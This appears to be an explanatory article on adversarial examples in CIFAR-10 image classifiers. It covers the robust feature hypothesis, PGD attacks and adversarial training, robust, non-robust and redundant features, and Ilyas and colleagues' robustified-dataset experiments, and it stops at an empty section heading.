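# Robust and redundant features in image classifiers: the robust feature hypothesis and its tests on CIFAR-10

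## Why would a classifier's features explain adversarial examples?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose numerical settings are learned from labelled pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier gives a wrong answer, though the change is too slight for a person to see. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep networks misclassify such pictures, and they have disagreed about the cause ever since. One proposed explanation, the robust feature hypothesis, is that the network uses patterns that do indicate the class but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) set out the hypothesis in this form in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* and tested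 it on two image collections. The smaller one, CIFAR-10, became the usual testing ground.

### CIFAR-10 and the networks trained on it

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap (pickup trucks appear in neither "automobile" nor "truck"). Experimenters train on 50,000 images and keep the other 10,000, 1,000 per class, for testing. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a classifier receives each image as a list of 3,072 numbers.

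CIFAR-10's small images keep the computation for training low, which matters when an experiment needs dozens of networks or a computationally demanding training method. The dataset is also hard enough to be informative, whereas MNIST, an older collection of handwritten digits, has pixels so close to pure black or white that rounding them removes much of an attacker's power. Ilyas and colleagues judged the full ImageNet collection too difficult and too computationally demanding for training robust networks, so they merged some of its classes into nine broad groups for their second set of experiments.

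A network processes the 3,072 numbers in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The last layer before the answer holds a list of numbers that summarise the image, and each of them is a feature: a function that turns an image into one number. A feature might measure how furry the pictured object is, or it might respond to a faint texture for which no language has a word. The final step is a weighted sum. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, Ilyas and colleagues write the classifier as

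$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f \cdot f(x)\Big)$$

where *f*(*x*) is the value of a feature on image *x*, *w* its weight and *b* a constant. With ten classes there are ten such sums, and the class with the highest total wins. Training adjusts features and weights together so as to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Any feature that helps to lower the loss is worth a weight, whether or not it would mean anything to a person.

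### Perturbations, budgets and attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the weakness in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class, and they found a hard-to-see change for every network and every image they tried. Random noise was far less harmful. On one small digit classifier, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Adversarial examples computed on one network also often fooled another with a different design, or one trained on entirely different images. A quirk of a single training run would not carry over to other networks in this way, so any explanation has to account for the transfer.

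"Small" needs a definition, and the perturbation budget, ε, supplies it. Two measures are common. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁, δ₂ and so on, one for each pixel value,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| .$$

An ℓ2 budget limits the total change, which an attacker may concentrate in a few pixels or spread over all of them. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each value separately, so all of them can change at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, motivated the ℓ∞ measure by noting that digital images with 8 bits per value discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that level.

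Within a budget, the attacker wants the perturbation that raises the loss most. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. It runs as follows:

1. Start from the image, usually shifted to a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, the direction of change in which the loss rises fastest.
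3. Take a small step that way. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every value moves by the same amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If the result lies outside the budget, bring it back to the nearest allowed point.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker instead lowers the loss for that class. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of full length ε.

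Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. Mądry and colleagues state it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's settings, *y* the correct class, *L* the loss and *S* the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, each batch of training images is perturbed with a few PGD steps against the current network, which then trains on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Random noise can't replace the attack, because it mostly cancels out along any one direction. In a digit classification experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network trained normally misclassified 89.4% of fast gradient sign examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size reduced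 this only to 86.2%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, and it depends on the attack and its budget. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 8 (out of 255 brightness levels), and it scored 87.3% on unaltered images. At the same budget, it scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. It scored 86.0%, close to its accuracy on unaltered images, when the perturbations were computed on a separate network with standard training. Attacks find only some of the damaging perturbations, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points ended at nearly the same loss, which is a reason to trust the method,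 but they could not rule out rare, worse perturbations that it misses.

Accuracy under attack depends as much on the attacker's budget. The standard CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues classified 95.25% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 4.49% under an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and none at 0.5. Their adversarially trained network classified 82.48% correctly at 0.25 and 70.90% at 0.5. The 70.90% is not comparable with the 45.8% above because the budgets differ. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, shifts each by about 2.3 brightness levels, while the ℓ∞ attacker may shift every value by 8.

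### Explanations before the robust feature hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues offered little more than an analogy to explain adversarial examples. They suggested that these examples might fill "pockets" of the image space that random sampling almost never hits but that lie close to every image, much as there is a fraction close to every number on a line. They did not explain why training would produce such pockets.

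Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. In a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average magnitude *m*, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε*mn*. This change grows with the number of values, so thousands of invisible changes add up to a large one. Deep networks contain many nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The success of the one-step attack, which treats the network as linear around the image, supports this account. Ilyas and colleagues object in an appendix that some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out more robust.

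*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) raised a different objection. Tanay and Griffin noted that the ordinary score also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation gains nothing relative to it. When they enlarged digit images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the required change was no less visible. They proposed that real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. The boundary between two classes may cut the sheet in the right place but tilt so far that it runs close to the sheet. This tilt barely reduces accuracy if it is in a direction in which the training images hardly vary. In linear classifiers, the effect grew as Tanay and Griffin weakened regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small), and they concluded that strong adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting, which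 means fitting accidents in the training sample. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt.

Ilyas and colleagues dispute the claim that overfitting causes adversarial examples. In their experiments, networks learned something from adversarial perturbations that also held for new, unaltered images, which they could not have learned from accidents of one training sample. This objection counts much less against the claim that the decision boundary leans along directions in which images hardly vary. Such a direction can still carry real information about the class, in which case the classifier is using information that is genuine but fragile.

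Other researchers looked to the geometry of high-dimensional space itself. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no error on 20 million random points, yet an attacker who stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. Random points themselves are much further apart: among 10,000 of them, the closest pair was 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues proved that on this task the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

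$$\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$$

where *p* is the accuracy, *n* the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ the function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions this comes to about 0.1, however cleverly the classifier arranges its errors. Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived similar bounds that hold for any shape of class boundary.

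Ilyas and colleagues reply that such barriers may exist but cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because people do train reasonably robust classifiers on real image collections. Photographs are also far from uniformly spread over a sphere. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that geometry alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

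*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford et al., 2019) relates the distance from an image to the decision boundary to the error rate under random noise, which is easy to measure. If noise of standard deviation σ causes errors with probability μ, and the boundary is flat, then the boundary lies σ·|Φ⁻¹(μ)| away. For example, noise of 0.1 per value with a 1% error rate puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23, although the noise across all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 5.5. Ford and colleagues found adversarial examples at roughly the predicted distances, so the boundary need not have an unusual shape. Ilyas and colleagues consider this account natural but incomplete because it doesn't explain why the classifier makes errors under noise.

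The remaining explanation is a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points in *d* dimensions. In a suitable range of overlap, a single labelled point is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. Keeping the error that low under an ℓ∞ attack of constant size requires a number of points that grows roughly as √*d*, and no learning method can do much better. They found a similar gap in real training. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified almost all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images.

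Ilyas and colleagues object to the two-cloud model on one narrow point. In their experiments on photographs, adversarial examples could serve as training examples of the class they imitate, but in the model this is impossible unless the attacker is so strong that no robust classifier exists. They otherwise accept the result and fit it into their own account, in which a network that must ignore fragile clues has less to learn from in each image and so needs more images.

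### A change of view

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that an adversarial perturbation may alter real evidence about the class, whereas most of these accounts place the fault in the classifier, the sample or the space and treat the perturbation as exploiting a mistake. Suppose a network separates cats (positive scores) from trucks (negative scores) with two features. The first responds to ears and fur, has a value of 0.8 on a given cat picture and carries a weight of 1. The second responds to a faint pattern that occurs more often in pictures of cats, and has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 2. The score is 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8, so the network answers "cat". An attacker then changes each pixel imperceptibly, which leaves the first feature at 0.8 but moves the second from 0.5 to −0.5. The score falls to 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the answer becomes "truck". The network calculated both scores correctly,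 and its second feature was a good guide to ordinary photographs, but the attacker could easily manipulate that feature.

On this view, features are either robust, meaning they stay informative under attack, or non-robust, meaning an attacker can break or reverse their link to the class within the perturbation budget. Adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks that learn from similar photographs pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples may also have other sources. Later researchers proposed superposition as one possible source, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with each other.

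If a classifier's features explain adversarial examples, then these examples depend on what is in the data and what the network learns from it, so experimenters can test the explanation by changing the training images. They can ask which features a trained classifier uses and which it needs. These are separate questions because a classifier may rely heavily on one pattern even when other patterns could have given it the same information about the class.

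## What do "robust", "non-robust" and "redundant" mean?

A redundant feature is a useful feature that the classifier could do without. Redundant features are easy to confuse with non-robust ones because the best-known example, very fine detail in photographs, seems to be both. Robustness has a formal definition, though one with a known gap, while researchers use "redundant" more loosely and in several senses.

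### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for a task with two classes, whose labels *y* are +1 and −1. Since any function from images to numbers may be a feature, they first put all features on one scale. They shift and stretch each feature until its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as informative. A feature *f* is then ρ-useful, for some positive number ρ, if

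$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho .$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over images *x* and labels *y* from the data distribution 𝒟. The product *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign. If the two classes are equally common, the average is the correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a feature that always equals the label and 0 for a feature unrelated to it. A feature with a negative correlation is also informative, because reversing its sign makes it useful.

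A feature is γ-robustly useful, for a positive γ, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma ,$$

where Δ(*x*) is the set of perturbations within the budget and "inf" stands for the lowest value that any of them can produce. The attacker sees each image and its label, picks the perturbation that does this feature the most harm, and only then does one take the average.

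A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but fails the robustness test for every γ ≥ 0. Failing at γ = 0 means that its correlation under attack is negative, so a feature whose correlation only drops from 0.9 to 0.01 still counts as robust. The label "robust" is meaningful only for a specified set of allowed perturbations Δ(*x*), since enlarging the set can lower the average correlation under attack but not raise it. The test also treats one feature at a time, whereas a real perturbation acts on all of a network's features at once, and reversing some may require leaving others intact.

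CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the formulas need extending. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, write out a version in which a feature φ returns one number per class and the average runs over the number for the correct class. Their condition for usefulness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\mathbb{I}_y\cdot\phi(x)\,\big]\ge\rho ,$$

where 𝕀ᵧ is a list with a 1 in the place of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. The formula still needs the centring of the two-class version, because otherwise a function that returned 1 for every class and every image would pass as useful. Crawford and colleagues also confine the discussion to what they call data features, meaning features with a statistical link to the data distribution. That leaves out the quirks of one particular network's weights.

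### A worked example

The definitions are loosely based on a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The model replaces each image with a short list of numbers, and the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Feature 1 equals the label with probability 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other features are weak, and each is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1. Tsipras and colleagues show that the average of *d* weak features has the correct sign more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√*d*.

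With η = 0.3, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 61.8% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss. The average of a hundred such features has the same mean, 0.3*y*, but its standard deviation is only 1/√100 = 0.1. Its sign is wrong only when it lands at least three standard deviations from its mean, so it is right 99.9% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues call this average a "meta-feature", and a classifier with standard training will rely on it because it predicts the label more accurately than feature 1.

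Now an attacker may change every number by up to 0.6. The attacker moves each weak feature by that amount against the label, so its mean goes from 0.3*y* to −0.3*y*, the mean for the other class. No single value looks odd, because 0.6 is well within the natural spread. But averaging reduces the noise without reducing the shift, so the average moves by six of its own standard deviations and is now right 0.1% of the time. If the shifts of 0.6 had random signs, the average would still be right about 99.5% of the time. Feature 1 can only move from 1 to 0.4, or from −1 to −0.4, so it keeps its sign and its 95% accuracy.

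| | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with the label | Correlation under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| One weak feature | 61.8% | 38.2% | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Average of 25 weak features | 93.3% | 6.7% | 0.83 | −0.83 |
| Average of 50 weak features | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Average of 100 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

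The last two columns follow from a formula for linear features, that is, weighted sums of the inputs. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that for such a feature, with weights *a* and a budget of ε,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma} .$$

The subtracted term is the harm the attacker can do. Its numerator is how far the attacker can move the weighted sum per unit of budget, which is the sum of the absolute weights under an ℓ∞ budget and the length of *a* under an ℓ2 budget. Its denominator is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the unaltered data. For the average of the hundred, each weight is 1/100, so the numerator is 1. The standard deviation over both classes together is √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.316, so the correlation is 0.3/0.316 = 0.95 and the attack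 lowers it by 0.6/0.316 = 1.90. For feature 1, the correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and the attack lowers it by 0.6.

By the same arithmetic, the average stops being robust at a budget of 0.3 and feature 1 at a budget of 0.9. Between 0.9 and 1, feature 1 counts as non-robust because its correlation under attack is negative, but it is still right 95% of the time because no change smaller than 1 can flip its sign. This is possible because the definitions use average values, which can fall while accuracy stays the same.

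The change needed to reverse the weak features shrinks as their number grows. With 10,000 of them, a mean of 0.03 gives the same 99.9% accuracy, and changing each feature by 0.06 is enough to reverse their average. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same build-up of tiny changes, but here the fragile average is also the best available evidence about the label.

### A gap in the definitions

Goh arrived at the formula while looking for useful, non-robust features in the simplest possible setting, linear features that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Goh first tried the singular vectors of the images, which are directions in pixel space ranked by how much the images vary along them. Directions of fine detail were both less useful and less robust than the rest, and no single direction was both clearly useful and non-robust. Goh therefore had to combine directions to get such features,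 and found two ways to do it.

One way to build a useful, non-robust feature is to add up many fragile directions, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation with the label. This is the same construction as the average of weak features, and it is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The other way is to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile one that is unrelated to the class. The mixture satisfies the definition, although neither component is both useful and fragile.

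To see how this happens with feature 1, let *z* be another number in the list, unrelated to the label, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Put on the common scale, it becomes 10*z*, and a change of 0.6 in *z* shifts it by 6. The mixture (feature 1 + 10*z*)/√2 has a correlation of 0.9/√2 = 0.64 with the label, all of it due to feature 1. Under attack, the correlation falls to (0.9 − 0.6 − 6)/√2, or about −4.0, nearly all of it due to *z*. (Values below −1 are possible because the scale comes from unaltered data.) An attacker who reverses this feature drowns out good evidence about the class with noise and hardly touches the evidence itself, which is much closer to the older idea of adversarial examples as mistakes.

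Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definitions allow such mixtures, but replied that their experiments rule them out as an explanation of the results. To build D_det, one of their relabelled training sets, they perturb every image of a class towards one fixed target class and give it that class's label, so cats perturbed towards deer are labelled "deer". If the network's non-robust features were all mixtures of Goh's kind, the perturbation would reverse only the useless component, and the useful component would still indicate a cat. A new network trained on these images would then learn to associate cat features with the label "deer", and would fail on ordinary photographs. But networks trained on D_det classify ordinary test images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have carried some real information about the target classes.

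Goh had made the same observation and found it surprising that the experiment could tell the two constructions apart when the definition could not. The reply shows convincingly that some of what the perturbations change is useful in its own right, but not how much. It also gives no way to tell, from the correlation of a single unit in a trained network with and without an attack, which kind of non-robust feature that unit is. Goh described finding a concise definition that separates the two kinds as an open problem, and Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such a definition was needed.

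### The hypothesis as separate claims

"Robust feature hypothesis" is a loose name. Ilyas and colleagues head their definitions "The Robust Features Model", and Crawford and colleagues write of the theory of non-robust features, which is more apt because the non-robust features do the explaining. Whatever the name, the hypothesis consists of at least three claims:

1. Ordinary image collections contain useful, non-robust features.
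2. Standard training produces classifiers that rely on these features.
3. Adversarial perturbations fool such classifiers by reversing these features.

The claim about image collections concerns only the photographs and the perturbation budget, so it could be true even if no network had ever learned from those photographs. It could also hold for CIFAR-10 and fail for another collection.

The claim about training needs its own evidence. Ilyas and colleagues remark that the mere existence of useful, non-robust features is enough to keep classifiers vulnerable, unless training discourages their use. This follows only if training picks up whatever is useful. In their model it does, because the simplest loss they consider is

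$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\cdot\Big(b+\sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big] ,$$

which for equally common classes equals minus the sum of each feature's weight times its correlation with the label. Correlation under attack doesn't appear in it, so robust and non-robust features are worth exactly the same. However, this loss also ignores overlap. A feature earns its full reward however many others already carry the same information. The losses in practical use behave differently, since further evidence hardly lowers them once a network is confident and correct. A real network might therefore leave a non-robust feature alone if robust ones had already settled the matter, and whether it does so is a question for experiment.

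The claim about perturbations has a strong form, that all adversarial examples arise from sensitivity to features that generalise well, and a weak form, that some do. Ilyas and colleagues suggest the strong form in their introduction, where they call adversarial vulnerability a "direct result" of this sensitivity, but they are committed only to the weak form because they also allow for other sources. Crawford and colleagues regard the theory as widely accepted but object that it overlooks "adversarial bugs", which are adversarial examples that neither add nor remove any feature of the data. Such examples refute the strong form but are consistent with the weak form.

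The explanation of transfer also assumes that separately trained networks share non-robust features. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, this follows because any accurate classifier has to use the weak features. Shifting all of them against the label therefore fools every such classifier, whichever sample it learned from.

### Redundant features

*Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) uses "redundant" for information in a training set that helps distinguish the classes but that a network can generalise well without. Its main example is the high-frequency content of CIFAR-10 images, meaning the changes in brightness and colour over very short distances. Removing this content from the training images lowers accuracy by only about three percentage points. The paper also mentions object position, illumination and colour as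 possible sources of redundant features. People can see all three, so redundant features can be visible.

To put this in symbols, let *A*(*F*) be the accuracy, on ordinary test images, of a network trained on data with the set of features *F*. A group of features *G* is redundant if

$$A(F) - A(F \setminus G)$$

is small, where *F* \ *G* is what remains after removing *G*. The network has to be trained afresh without *G*, so that it can make the most of the other features. Deleting *G* only from the images shown to a finished network would measure how far that network uses *G*, not whether it needs it.

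In the worked example, the weak features are highly redundant. Any 50 of them give 98.3% accuracy and any 25 give 93.3%, compared with 99.9% for all hundred. Redundancy here is a matter of degree, and it applies to groups of features as much as to single ones. Removing one weak feature barely changes accuracy, but removing all of them lowers it to 95%, the accuracy of feature 1 alone.

Feature 1 is also redundant. Even with ideal weights, adding it to the hundred weak features raises accuracy only from 99.87% to 99.95%. Under attack, however, the weak features alone are right only 0.1% of the time, so a classifier has to rely on feature 1. The definition above refers only to ordinary accuracy, so a feature it counts as redundant may still be necessary for robust accuracy.

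"Redundant" also has two other common meanings in work on images and networks. One is repetition within an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained networks to fill in missing parts of pictures. They hid about 75% of each picture, because a network can guess a single missing patch from its neighbours with little understanding of the scene. When they raised the share of hidden patches to this level, the accuracy of a simple classifier built on what the network had learned rose from 54.6% to 73.5%. The redundancy they were trying to reduce is a relation between pixels and doesn't depend on the image's class. A patch of sky is easy to predict from the sky around it, whether or not sky helps to tell ships from airplanes.

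In its other sense, "redundant" describes duplicate units in a network. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) call a unit redundant if its activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units in the same layer. Such duplication seems common in the last layer of wide networks trained on CIFAR-10. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that a large enough random selection of units from that layer performs about as well as a whole network of the same width as the selection. But duplicate units do not imply redundant information in the images. If fifty units all respond to the one pattern that separates two classes, the network can still separate the classes after losing 49 of them, as long as the pattern is present in the images.

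Research on natural abstractions, which are concepts that many different learners would arrive at independently, treats redundancy as what makes a concept stable. *Natural Abstractions*, by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, gives the example of a gear's rotation speed, which can be worked out from any small patch of the gear. *Natural Latents*, by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), proves that under certain assumptions a learner can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another learner's model only if each part of the data is enough to determine the concept. In this research, "redundant" describes the information that all the parts carry, whereas Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use the word for one of the features that carry the information.

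### Features can be robust, redundant, both or neither

Redundancy protects a classifier against accidental failures, as it does in engineering. A classifier that averages the hundred weak features can lose half of them at random with little effect. But redundancy does not protect it against an attacker who shifts all hundred in the same direction, because the features share a weakness. A feature that the network can spare is not necessarily fragile either. Feature 1, for example, is both redundant and robust.

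*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest case of a feature that is not redundant. Each example in its artificial dataset is a point in 100 dimensions. One direction separates the two classes perfectly, with one class at +5 and the other at −5, and the remaining 99 directions contain only noise. The separating direction is not redundant, because without it a classifier could only guess. It is robust, because its correlation with the label is 1 and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can reduce this only to 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If the classes were at +0.5 and −0.5 instead, the same attacker could reduce the correlation to 1 − 1/0.5 = −1. The feature would then be non-robust, but still not redundant.

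| | Redundant | Not redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Feature 1 in the worked example, as long as the weak features are present | The only informative direction, with the classes at +5 and −5 |
| Non-robust | Any single weak feature in the worked example; probably much of the fine detail in CIFAR-10 images | The only informative direction, with the classes at +0.5 and −0.5 |

The entry for CIFAR-10 is less certain than the others because nobody has a full list of the features in real photographs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues infer that networks use the fine detail because small changes to it change their predictions, and that it is redundant because training without it lowers accuracy by only three percentage points. But the patterns within the fine detail may not all belong in the same cell. The three-point loss may come from patterns that are non-robust and that nothing else in the image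 can replace. A robust classifier would have to give up these patterns, which would lower its accuracy on ordinary images much more than giving up redundant ones.

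## Does removing non-robust features from the training images make a classifier robust?

If classifiers are vulnerable because they learn useful but non-robust features, then standard training on images without those features should produce a robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019. They rebuilt every CIFAR-10 training image to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network responds to, because they could not delete the non-robust features one by one. They published the robustified dataset, D_R, and other researchers have been re-testing it since.

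### Building the robustified set

The aim is a training set in which every feature *f* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] = \begin{cases}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] & \text{if } f\in F_C\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where 𝒟 is the original data and *F_C* is the set of features that the adversarially trained network *C* uses. These features should be as useful as before, and all others should be useless. In practice, *F_C* consists of the units in the network's last layer before the class scores. With *g*(*x*) for the list of their values on image *x*, the procedure runs as follows:

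1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 (a common network design with 50 layers) on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image *x* with label *y* as the target, and pick another training image at random as the starting point.
3. Change the pixels of the starting image by gradient descent so as to shrink the distance ‖*g*(*x_r*) − *g*(*x*)‖₂, where *x_r* is the image under construction. Each step has an ℓ2 length of 0.1.
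4. After 1,000 steps, store *x_r* with the target's label *y*.
5. Do the same for every training image, then train a new network on the results with standard training and test it on ordinary photographs.

Step 3 works like an adversarial attack with no limit on how much the image can change. The steps could cover a total distance of 100, and no two CIFAR-10 images are more than √3072 ≈ 55 apart, so the image can change completely. The final images look like members of the target's class.

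The search has to start from a random image. If it started from the target, the distance would already be zero and the image would keep all its features, including the non-robust ones. Another image of the same class would be little better, because it would contain that class's non-robust features. A randomly chosen image also contains non-robust features, but they are unrelated to the new label. One robustified cat may contain faint traces of a truck and the next one traces of a frog, so a network cannot use these traces to recognise cats.

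This reasoning assumes that the procedure does not change the features outside *F_C*, which Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge they could not enforce. For example, suppose the adversarially trained network uses the feature *w*·*x* and ignores *v*·*x*, where *w* and *v* are unit vectors in pixel space. Moving the image a distance *t* along *w* changes the first feature by *t* and the second by *t*(*w*·*v*). If *w*·*v* is 0.3, a change of 2 in the first feature changes the second by 0.6. The second feature then becomes correlated with the label, even though the adversarially trained network never used it. Real features are not linear, but they can overlap in the same way.

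As a control, the team repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one. Most images in this control set, D_NR, still look like the starting image, so their labels would look wrong to a person. If the procedure itself created robustness, regardless of which features it preserved, networks trained on D_NR would be robust too.

### How robust are networks trained on it?

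Ilyas and colleagues report the following accuracies on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, in per cent, with PGD attacks under an ℓ2 budget. In the variants that start from noise, the search ran for 10,000 steps from random pixel values.

| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
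| Standard, robustified set | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Standard, robustified set started from noise | 84.10 | 48.27 | 29.40 |
| Standard, control set | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Standard, control set started from noise | 45.60 | 1.50 | 0.0 |

Standard training on the robustified set produced a network that was fairly robust at the smaller budget, while training on the original or control set produced a fragile one. The control is convincing because it differs from the robustified set only in the network that supplied the features. Starting from noise made the control images so unlike photographs that the network trained on them fell to 45.60% accuracy on ordinary images, but it did not hurt results with the robustified set and improved them at the larger budget.

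Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied to critics of their work in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They treat the robustified set as a counterexample to any claim that a certain network design or optimisation method makes networks vulnerable whatever the data. The same design and method produced a partly robust network when trained on the altered images, so vulnerability depends at least partly on the data. They do not hold the data solely responsible, since some network designs might be unable to learn the features that cause the vulnerability.

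The table gives much less support to the stronger idea that robustness depends only on the training images. The network trained on the robustified set retains 58% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25, but only 31% at 0.5 (41% when the images started from noise). It is also less accurate on unaltered images. The procedure is not useful as a practical defence, because it requires an adversarially trained network that is better on every measure than the one it produces.

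Ilyas and colleagues measured where the robustness is lost. Under attack with a budget of 0.25, their network correctly classified 77.33% of its own robustified training images, 62.49% of robustified test images, and 48.27% of ordinary test images. Roughly half of the drop therefore comes from overfitting and half from the difference between robustified images and photographs. Even on its own training images, the network did worse under attack than the adversarially trained network does on new images (82.48%).

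### Does the procedure copy the robust network?

Every robustified image depends on the adversarially trained network, so the new network might have copied its robustness from that one. Researchers call this distillation, a term that usually means training a new network to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their experiment is a form of distillation, but one that changes only the images, not the training process.

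The objection could mean that the images encode the old network's weights. This is unlikely, because the team got the same results when the new network had a different design from the old one, and the weights of one design are of no use in another. Engstrom and colleagues gave this answer when Eric Wallace raised the possibility of distillation for the relabelled sets, and it applies here too. They also mention that other researchers tried and failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, from its predictions on random inputs.

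A weaker version of the objection is that the images pass the old network's features on to the new one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is exactly their hypothesis. The reply is fair, because if a network's robustness depends on which features it learns from its training images, the hypothesis is right on that point. But the reply also implies that the robustness originally came from adversarial training. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could find the robust features in photographs without first training a robust network.

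### Stronger attacks

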